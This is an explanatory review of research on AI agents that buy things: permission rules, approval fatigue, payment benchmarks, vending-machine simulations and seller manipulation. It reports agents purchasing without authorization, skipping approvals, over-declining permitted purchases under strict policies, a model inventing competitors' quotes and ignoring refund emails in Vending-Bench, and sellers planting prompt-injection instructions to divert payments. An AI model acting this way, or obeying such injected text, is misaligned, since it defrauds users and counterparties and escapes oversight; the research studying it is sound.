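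Each set of cases starts with a purchase that has nothing wrong with it. The product suits the shopper, the product information settles her main worry, she can return it, it is in stock, and it costs 60% of her stated limit. Most of the other cases change only one condition, so any difference in the answers has to come from that change.

Even when everything was favourable, the annotators did not allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. In 33 of these they wanted the agent to ask first, and in four they didn't want it to buy at all. Across all the cases, they allowed automatic purchase twice as often for hotels (50%) as for clothes (25%). This ranking may not hold for travellers spending their own money, because Accenture's survey found that people are especially reluctant to hand over travel to an agent.

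Shimizu and colleagues then gave the cases to 16 models from four companies. When the price was 20% above a stated limit, the models went ahead in only 0.4% of cases. Below the limit, price hardly mattered. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models went ahead 91% to 99% of the time, whether the item cost 12% of the limit or 90%. A user who would pay $400 for a hotel room but wants to be asked before the agent spends more than $250 should therefore set the limit at $250.

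How cautious the models were under other conditions depended on the wording of the user's instruction, which ranged from buying only if certain to just buying the best match. With non-refundable hotel rooms, they held back in 81% of cases under the most cautious wording and 10% under the most permissive. When product information was missing or contradictory, they almost always held back under the cautious wording and did so about 60% of the time under the permissive one. When information was missing, adding a low-stock notice made people more careful, but it made the models more likely to buy under the permissive wording. Models also went ahead with 89% of products that poorly matched the shopper's taste.

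In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model bought the product even though it had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

### Telling the agent where the line is

Shimizu and colleagues measured overreach by looking at cases in which an annotator had not authorized an automatic purchase. The models bought in 39% to 87% of these cases. Across all cases, they asked for confirmation only 4% of the time, whereas people chose "confirm first" half the time. The prompt had told the models that the user wanted the purchase completed and didn't want to hear from them unless truly necessary, so these rates describe agents set up to complete purchases with little interruption, which is how many companies will want to sell them. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.5, so current models may do better.

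The researchers then gave each model a short policy based on one annotator's answers, with rules such as "confirm first when nonreturnable". Every model improved, and the rate of unauthorized purchases fell to between 11% and 48%. But the models also became more cautious than necessary, and the share of permitted purchases they failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. Because each policy came from answers to the same cases, the test measures how well a model follows a policy, not how well the policy would cover new purchases.

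Another approach is to have a second, cheaper model check each purchase. It reads the shopper's main worry and the product information, and if the information doesn't settle the worry, the agent asks the shopper before buying. Applied to the recorded decisions, this check eliminated every purchase on weak evidence, with about a quarter as many questions as asking every time. The buying model's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of those purchases. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had deliberately removed or muddled the evidence the checker looks for. The checker also doesn't read the return policy, so it would have passed a quiet, well-reviewed, non-refundable room at $380.

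### One person's line is not another's

The annotators often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about whether a purchase could be undone and least about price and taste. A provider could therefore reasonably make "ask before buying anything non-refundable" the default for everyone, but it should let each user set their own price limit.

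Low agreement also means the experiment has no single correct answer to score a model against. It can only compare the model's answers with those of particular people, who were the researchers' contacts playing someone else. Two of them were or later became co-authors, although removing their answers didn't change the main results. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from people whose own answers would vary from day to day.

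People's decisions about when an agent may buy without asking are partly predictable. After 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple statistical model predicted whether that person would allow automatic purchase in other cases with a median accuracy of 79%. But an agent that always asked would have been right roughly two-thirds of the time, because the annotators allowed automatic purchase in only about a third of all cases. More than a third of the purchases the model would have let through were ones the annotator had not authorized. For the one annotator who judged every case, a model trained on answers about clothes was also almost useless for predicting answers about hotels, and vice versa.

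These answers would be misleading if an agent collected them from its user's ordinary approvals. A user who approves an order has agreed to that purchase, but she may still have wanted to be asked. If she approves orders without reading them, the agent will learn that she accepts almost anything.

### Rules that only say "ask"

Users can instead write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, errands and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, including a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

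One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let through actions that looked safe and referred the rest to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by writing four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Model refers doubtful actions | Write rules first |
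|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Insurance approved when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Lounge pass approved when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

After adjustment, writing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference between writing rules and using the model was smaller and not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of questions, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent on the rules.

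The rules protected people so poorly because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on spending. The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133.

The rule-writers blocked less overreach than the first group because they approved more of the questions they were asked. If they had approved 40%, as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly matching that group. Putting off the decision doesn't fully explain the result, because the first group also decided everything at the last moment. Some of the rule-writers' higher approval rate may come from strict participants who chose "never" and so weren't asked. But even if all 31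 blocked actions count as refusals, their approval rate is still 58%.

Yan's experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved more. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that they have already been careful. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped. The opinions participants gave before the exercise were not a much better guide to what they would approve. In 56 cases, a participant said beforehand that the agent should never do something, then chose an "ask" rule that covered it. When the agent asked, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

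Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, but a person who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent phone the airport, which is unlikely to do serious harm. The money was also imaginary. The experiment is good evidence that an "ask" rule does little to prevent overreach, but weaker evidence that people regret the actions they approve.

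A rule limits an agent only if it allows or forbids something, and "spending money" is too broad a category for either. A rule against all spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass, while "never buy travel extras" would have blocked only the lounge pass. "Buy cat litter from this shop for up to $80" would let the agent make a common purchase without asking. Yan suggests that an agent could watch for repeated approvals and propose narrow rules like these for the user to confirm.

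Shimizu and colleagues count their checker as successful when it turns a purchase into a question for the user. If users answered those questions as Yan's rule-writers did, the checker would stop only a third of those purchases, though users would at least have agreed to the rest.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who get many requests to stop paying attention to what they approve. The largest measurements come from programming, where an agent may ask permission for hundreds of commands a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That could mean that most commands are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused.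 The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers missed the danger early on. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Shoppers may well do better, since "$380, non-refundable" is easier to understand than a line of code. When Claude Code presents whole plans instead of single commands, users reject 39% of them.

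People also approve bad requests because the screen leaves out what they need to know. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke an instruction the user had given. With a conventional approval screen, participants approved 55.0% of these, even though 12 decisions are too few to tire anyone much. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%. The rate fell to 24.2% when the screen also quoted the user's original instruction and linked the action to the steps that led to it.

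With this protection, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the instruction and the history at all. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced bad approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the full protection could be chance. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

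Asking more questions could be less safe than asking fewer, because the person answering gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When an automated guard referred all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred the riskiest 64%, 42% did. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one bad request among many dull ones. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people, and the actions were programming commands. The simulated reviewer also never recovers with rest, so the results are weak evidence about a shopper who gets three questions a week, days apart.

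Some people turn off an agent's questions when it asks too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had automatic approval. A shopper whose agent asks about every carton of milk may also turn off the questions, and the agent will then book a hotel without asking her.

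### Babysitting

Some users call supervising an agent this closely "babysitting." In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) report a Reddit post by someone who babysits most of an agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work without the agent. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for complaints about how agents carry out delegated work, and sorted the 6,623 instances they found into 23 types.

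Agents that took serious or hard-to-reverse actions without asking drew 276 complaints, and agents that asked unnecessarily drew 81. These counts don't show which failure is more common, since few people bother to post about a needless question. Better evidence comes from a follow-up study, in which 73 experienced users rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. They also expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice, and they considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice.

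That is a good argument for asking, because a user who gets a needless question at least knows about it. If the agent silently accepts a no-refund clause, she may find out only when her trip is canceled. But most of the posts were about programming, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure.

People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often rewrote their instructions or checked the work themselves. Better instructions help, as the policies in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment did, but those policies still left many unauthorized purchases. Checking everything by hand means the user has to supervise the agent constantly again.

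### Should an agent ask about every purchase?

The simplest argument for asking every time is that people in both experiments usually wanted it. In Yan's experiment, requiring approval for every action also blocked the most overreach. People value having a say even apart from any mistake it might prevent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, describes "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did a job well but regrets that it acted without permission. Fifteen of the students wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do.

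Most households buy few things compared with the number of commands a programming agent runs. If an agent makes five purchases a week and each approval takes half a minute, approving every purchase takes its user two and a half minutes a week. That seems worth the time for a new agent, or for one that buys mainly clothes and travel. Asking also lets the user learn what the agent gets wrong before she lets it buy anything alone.

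The case against asking every time is that approval protects people less than it appears to. Participants in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve each action still let 40% of the overreach through. As orders increase, users approve them as a formality, and an important request looks like all the unimportant ones. An agent can also skip the question, as three of the four models in Bank-World sometimes did, unless the payment software blocks payments the user hasn't approved.

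These objections are strong enough to rule out asking every time for someone who places more than a few orders a week. Narrow rules can cover routine purchases, and the agent can ask only about purchases that are expensive, unusual or hard to undo. For purchases that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel. This works for cat litter but not for a non-refundable room, because a user who is asleep would miss the countdown and lose $380.

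*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Yan's summary of the findings, users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect.

Better questions would help under whichever rule the user chooses. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the fullest screen raised the share of errors caught from 45% to 76%. In the delegation model's formula, that increase lowers the price at which a $2 review is worthwhile from about $296 to $176. For the hotel booking, the screen should show the user's exact request for a refundable room directly above the words "non-refundable, $380". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly recommends that permission requests show whether the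 user can recover from the action.

A company can also test whether its approvers read the orders they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. The finance department could occasionally send a department head an order for fixed-height desks, shown with a request for adjustable ones, and cancel the order before payment if he approves it. If he misses several such errors, the company should send him fewer orders or display them more clearly, and stop relying on his approval as a check until he does better.

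## How well agents spend money in tests

The delegation model's rule for when an agent should ask before buying used a made-up error rate of 3%. Researchers have since measured how agents handle money, in purchases that included 120 eggs for a café with no stove and financial data costing a tenth of a cent.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data for a client. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. The agents paid through x402 in a dollar stablecoin, and the payments actually settled on a public blockchain, so the researchers could compare every quote with the amount paid. In one payment task, the agent had to work out the combined market value of two companies from share prices and share counts. All 12 models bought the same four items for three cents and calculated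 the value correctly.

Of the 80 payment tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation and accounting, 27 tested buying within a budget, and 26 involved dishonest sellers. The models passed 85% of the calculation tasks, 94% of the budget tasks and 66% of those with dishonest sellers.

| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Dishonest-seller tasks passed (of 26) | Tasks with a payment or budget error (of 80) | "Waste" per $100 |
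|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | 0 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 0 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | 0 | $33.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | 0 | $24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | 0 | $26.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | 4 | $37.7 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 | 10 | $58.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 | 19 | $58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | 12 | $58.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 | 20 | $66.4 |
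| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | 28 | $65.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | 26 | $70.8 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 27% of the tasks with dishonest sellers. A company that tested it only with honest sellers could wrongly conclude that it was safe to trust with money.

### Paying twice

Two simple tricks accounted for 79% of the 141 times a seller's trap worked. In one, the seller quotes more than its listed price, and agents paid the higher price in 60 of 343 cases. In the other, the seller asks for a second payment for data the agent has already bought, and agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Much depended on the model. Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, while Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

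In one task that Chen and colleagues describe, Sonnet and Opus had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 apiece when a seller asked for payment again for a filing sheet. Sonnet paid another $0.001. Opus refused and bought the sheet from a different seller for $0.010. Sonnet failed the task for paying twice, although its client spent $0.009 less than Opus's client. The repeat payment was harmless at that price, but paying twice for a $50 order would cost the client an extra $50.

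Neither trick takes much judgment to detect. A wallet could keep its own receipts, compare each charge with the listed price, and hold any order for an item the user has already bought. It should ask the user to confirm a repeat order instead of refusing it, because she may want to buy the item again.

Checking the seller's identity would not reveal overcharging. Srivastava and Paul (2026) point out in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that a genuine seller, with the correct name and payment address, can deliver a genuine service and still overcharge. They also tested a widely used security scanner on four kinds of fraud that should be visible in an agent's reasoning. The scanner detected none of them, though it did detect an ordinary attempt to hijack the agent, which they included as a control. Srivastava and Paul work for a company that publishes a competing detector.

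### What "waste per $100" counts

Chen and colleagues also estimate how much of a client's money each model wastes. If a payment task fails, they count its whole cost as wasted, including the cost of running the model. If a research answer scores 80 out of 100, they count 20% of its cost. They then imagine that a client spends $100, half on each kind of work:

W = 50 · r_P + 50 · r_F

where r_P and r_F are the wasted shares of the payment and research costs. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% on payments and 39.2% on research, so W is $1.35 plus $19.60, or about $21.

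Over $19 of the $21 is the cost of computing for Fable's answers that lost marks, not money that sellers cheated its client out of. Fable made no payment errors. It spent an average of $2.21 per research question, of which less than one cent went on data, so only about 15 cents of the $50 for research would reach any seller. For the 12 models, computing made up between 58% and 99.9% of research costs.

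Even the part of the estimate labelled "money loss" is mostly computing costs. Sonnet's payment tasks cost 44 cents each on average, so one duplicate charge of $0.001 can add about 44 cents to its recorded losses.

Lost marks are also a doubtful measure of lost value. An answer that scores 80 may be all the client needs, or it may be useless because it lacks the part that mattered. On one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same hourly price data. GLM scored 87 and Luna scored zero, so a sound purchase was worthless to Luna's client. Expensive questions also count for more in the formula. GPT-6 Astra lost 31% of the marks on an average question, but its wasted share of research costs was 65.5%, because it spent most on questions where it did badly.

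The payment results matter most to someone who uses an agent to buy goods. Fable has the lowest waste until payments make up about 83% of total spending. Sol has the lowest from there to 97%, and Astra has the lowest above 97%. Sol's payment tasks cost 26 cents each, compared with $1.43 for Fable and 7 cents for Luna. On a $50 order, saving 19 cents by choosing Luna over Sol isn't worth the risk, since Luna made a payment or budget error in a third of its tasks.

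The benchmark has several weaknesses. Budgets were tiny (the two published examples allow $0.024 and $0.06), and each model attempted each task only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models tested, did the first round of marking for the research answers, though the researchers reviewed every score by hand. All three authors work for BlockRun, which operates the service that ran the models and so has a commercial interest in agents that pay for things.

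### Restocking for months at a time

A payment task ends after a few purchases, so it can't show whether an agent still spends sensibly after hundreds of orders. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs, tests this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine, buying stock and setting prices. Each job is simple, but early models often got worse over time.

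According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over $8,000, as Futurism reported. By late July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times as much, though the estimate doesn't come from people who played.

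The latest tests also show how an agent treats other people when only the agent's bank balance is scored. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 deceived others less than its predecessors did and also earned less. Opus 5 then went back to inventing competitors' quotes to push suppliers' prices down. In six runs of a version where agents compete, it paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because nothing would happen to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of what isn't scored, but a real operator would have to deal with the angry customers.

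Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, but TechFeed reports that this was its average in the version of the test where it ran alone. In the competition, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind Sol's $7,400.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers who did not design Vending-Bench. *AutoVend* put each of five models in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with 40,000 yuan to start. It based customer demand on a real vending company's sales records and compared the models with a conventional program that orders stock by formula, using the previous 30 days of sales.

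| Buyer | Average final assets (yuan) | Spread between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 34,000 |
| Conventional program | 211,000 | None (one run reported) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 17,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 27,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42,000 |

All 15 runs by language models made money, but only Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. For routine restocking, a company should therefore try an ordering formula before paying for an agent.

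Some of the weaker models' purchases were plainly unnecessary. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although some of them had stopped selling. It bought 80 more units of one product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek once paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

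Buying too little can be just as costly. Sonnet threw away only 0.16% of its stock by cost, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time. It finished fourth of the five agents, although an operator who looked only at bad purchases would have rated it the best buyer.

Computing was a minor expense here compared with the purchases. Sol's computing cost about 80 times as much as DeepSeek's, but its assets still grew by 1,117 yuan for every dollar spent on computing. The results come from three runs of each model in a single simulated world. Kimi's results varied so much that a company using it once might easily get half or one and a half times its average.

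### Project Vend and its successors

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the vending test into a real office in 2025. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks with a loss became rare. However, Claudius could not pay by itself, so a person had to check every purchase. The results are therefore better evidence of how it chose goods and set prices than of what it would do if it could pay by itself.

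Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Seymour refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. An approval step like this adds little protection, even though its records would contain many refusals.

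Another mistake was small enough to pass almost any spending limit. An employee asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January. The agents were arranging a $260 contract for 400 pounds until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Anthropic suspects that many such problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so acted more like an obliging friend than a shopkeeper.

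Wall Street Journal reporters tested both setups in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The reporters also persuaded it to give away its stock, and it went broke.

These models are now old, and Andon Labs has since given newer ones more money and more freedom. It gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a shop in San Francisco, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports. Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle.

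The shop had lost about $13,000 by April, and a reporter who visited in September found no customers. It is hard to say how much of the loss came from bad purchases, because Backlund and Petersson had signed a lease at $7,500 a month, and less than two months' rent would account for the $13,000.

A café in Stockholm offers clearer examples of bad buying. Andon Labs gave its agent Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000. Within about a month, Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink (Landymore 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of that spending was for setting up the café, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and 6,000 napkins. It bought eggs too. When the baristas said they had no stove, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode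 (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of that window, Mona can no longer take it into account. This limit probably doesn't explain the repeat payments in Chen and colleagues' much shorter tasks, where agents could look up their purchases.

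Mona's purchasing may no longer be the café's main problem. By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

### From a test score to a spending limit

News reports about the café list Mona's strangest orders but don't count its sensible ones, so an operator can't use them to estimate an error rate for the approval rule. In the Agent Money Benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 made a payment or budget error in 15% of tasks, but the researchers had built about a third of the tasks around dishonest sellers. That figure probably overestimates the error rate for a company that buys from three suppliers it has known for years.

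The results for each trick are more useful, because an operator can combine them with her own estimate of how often sellers try it. Suppose she places 200 orders of $50 a month, and one in 200 leads to a demand for a second payment. An agent that always pays, as Sonnet did, would lose about $50 a month. An agent that always refuses would lose nothing, but Opus's nine refusals are weak evidence that it always will, because an agent that paid 28% of the time would have a one-in-20 chance of refusing nine times in a row.

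Perfect scores need similar caution. Five models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks, but an agent with a true error rate of 3.7% would get the same result about one time in 20. At that rate, a user should review any order above $54, assuming a review costs $2 and catches every mistake, and she can't get her money back. The agent's error rate would have to be about 0.5% or less before she let it book the $380 non-refundable room without review. Showing that with the same confidence would take roughly 570 tasks without a mistake. Those tasks would also have to test for more than payment errors, since the agent that booked that room paid the correct price to a real hotel.

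Scores also change between versions of a model. Claude Fable 5.1 made payment or budget errors in four tasks, while Fable 5.2 made none.

A test with a budget of a few cents can't show how an agent would handle $5,000, or how hard a seller would work to get it. An agent's average loss is also a poor guide to how large a single loss could be. Suppose one agent wastes $50 on two orders in every 100, while another makes a $10,000 mistake once in 10,000 orders. Both lose $1 per order on average. In a test of 80 orders, the first has an 80% chance of making at least one mistake, while the second has about a 1% chance. A $400 limit that the agent can't override would reduce the second agent's average loss to at most 4 cents per order, but wouldn't change the first agent's. The operator can therefore use measured error rates to decide which orders to review, but she should base the limit on how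 much she can afford to lose at once.

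## Sellers' influence and the agent's conflicts of interest

A spending limit caps what a user can lose on one order, but it doesn't determine which order the agent places. If forty hotels have a refundable room under $400, the agent can book any of them without breaking its instructions, and each hotel wants to be chosen. A hotel can influence the agent through what the agent reads or by paying the company that supplies it, and in both cases the card issuer sees an ordinary hotel charge.

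### Position, badges and reviews

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure what influences an agent's choices. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings, in two rows of four, for goods such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. For each type of product, the researchers made 500 random versions of the page by shuffling the positions, altering the prices, ratings and review counts, and attaching badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". The agent then had to buy one item for a typical person with no particular requirements.

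They fitted a standard model of choice to the results. Each item j has a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, and the agent chooses it with probability

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum covers all eight items. The model makes it possible to convert any advantage into the price increase that would cancel it out. The table shows how much more a seller could charge, without losing sales, after gaining each advantage.

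| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | About a third | 67% | About a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy a $20 desk lamp just as often if it gained the badge and its price rose to $38. The largest figures are probably rough, because the researchers tested only modest price changes.

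Some of these responses are sensible, since a badge and a thousand good reviews are some evidence of a lamp's quality, at least if the shop is honest. But the researchers had chosen the lamp's position at random, so it was no guide to quality. GPT-4.1 favored the first column and Claude the middle two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row before an update and the top row after it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and neither did replacing the web page with structured data, which Mastercard recommends to shops for other reasons.

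The agents also sometimes missed clearly better offers. When the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a different one 28.7% of the time.

All three models are now old. A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, shows results from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports effects in the same directions but doesn't give their sizes. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models to data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected less than it did with people. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the ranking.

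### Descriptions written for a machine

The shop decides where a product appears, but sellers usually write their own descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model one product's details and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal more to the buying agent, without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the rewrite with 200 after it. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

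The results behind these averages varied widely. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically clear difference, while one for a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. Each product got only one rewrite, and no competitor responded with its own. A seller can test thousands of versions against the model its customers use, so it could probably gain more than this until its competitors do the same.

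Other sellers will lie. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a market that they simulated at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The customer's gain from a purchase was

utility = value × fit − price

An order's fit is 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a customer who needs parking and doesn't get it loses the whole price. Some businesses put false information in their descriptions, including claims of Michelin recognition, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others tried prompt injection, adding fake instructions for the agent to choose them.

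Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well except against the most aggressive fake instructions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

A simpler tactic, answering first, worked on all the models. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Accepting the first of several equal offers doesn't harm the customer, but an agent that never waits will also miss better offers. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could end up competing on response speed instead of price and quality. An operator could prevent this with ordinary software that collects offers for a minute, then gives them to the agent together in random order.

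Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. An agent that searches two hundred hotels may therefore serve its user worse than one that starts from a good shortlist. But whoever draws up that shortlist has a lot of influence over the booking.

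### Bargaining with the merchant's agent

In Wagman's holiday example, the airline's agent made a counteroffer that removed the checked bags, and the user's agent accepted it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) studied negotiations between agents in consumer markets. According to the summary in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), some models bargained much better than others, and agents sometimes overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

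To bargain well, an agent needs some idea of what its user would pay, and a merchant would profit from having the same information. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded volunteers' belongings, each volunteer first told Claude what they would pay and how much they wanted for their own things, and those answers went into their agent's instructions.

Alavi and Nozari tested how much a buying agent reveals about what its customer would pay. The agent discussed headphones with a sales agent for up to four rounds, and a third agent read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent had a confidential budget between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had no figure, only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile with an expensive sound system at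 home. The researchers had privately assigned each description a maximum price in the same range.

| | Description only | Confidential budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the estimate for each extra dollar of the true maximum | $1.00 | $0.21 |
| Average error | $48 | $92 |

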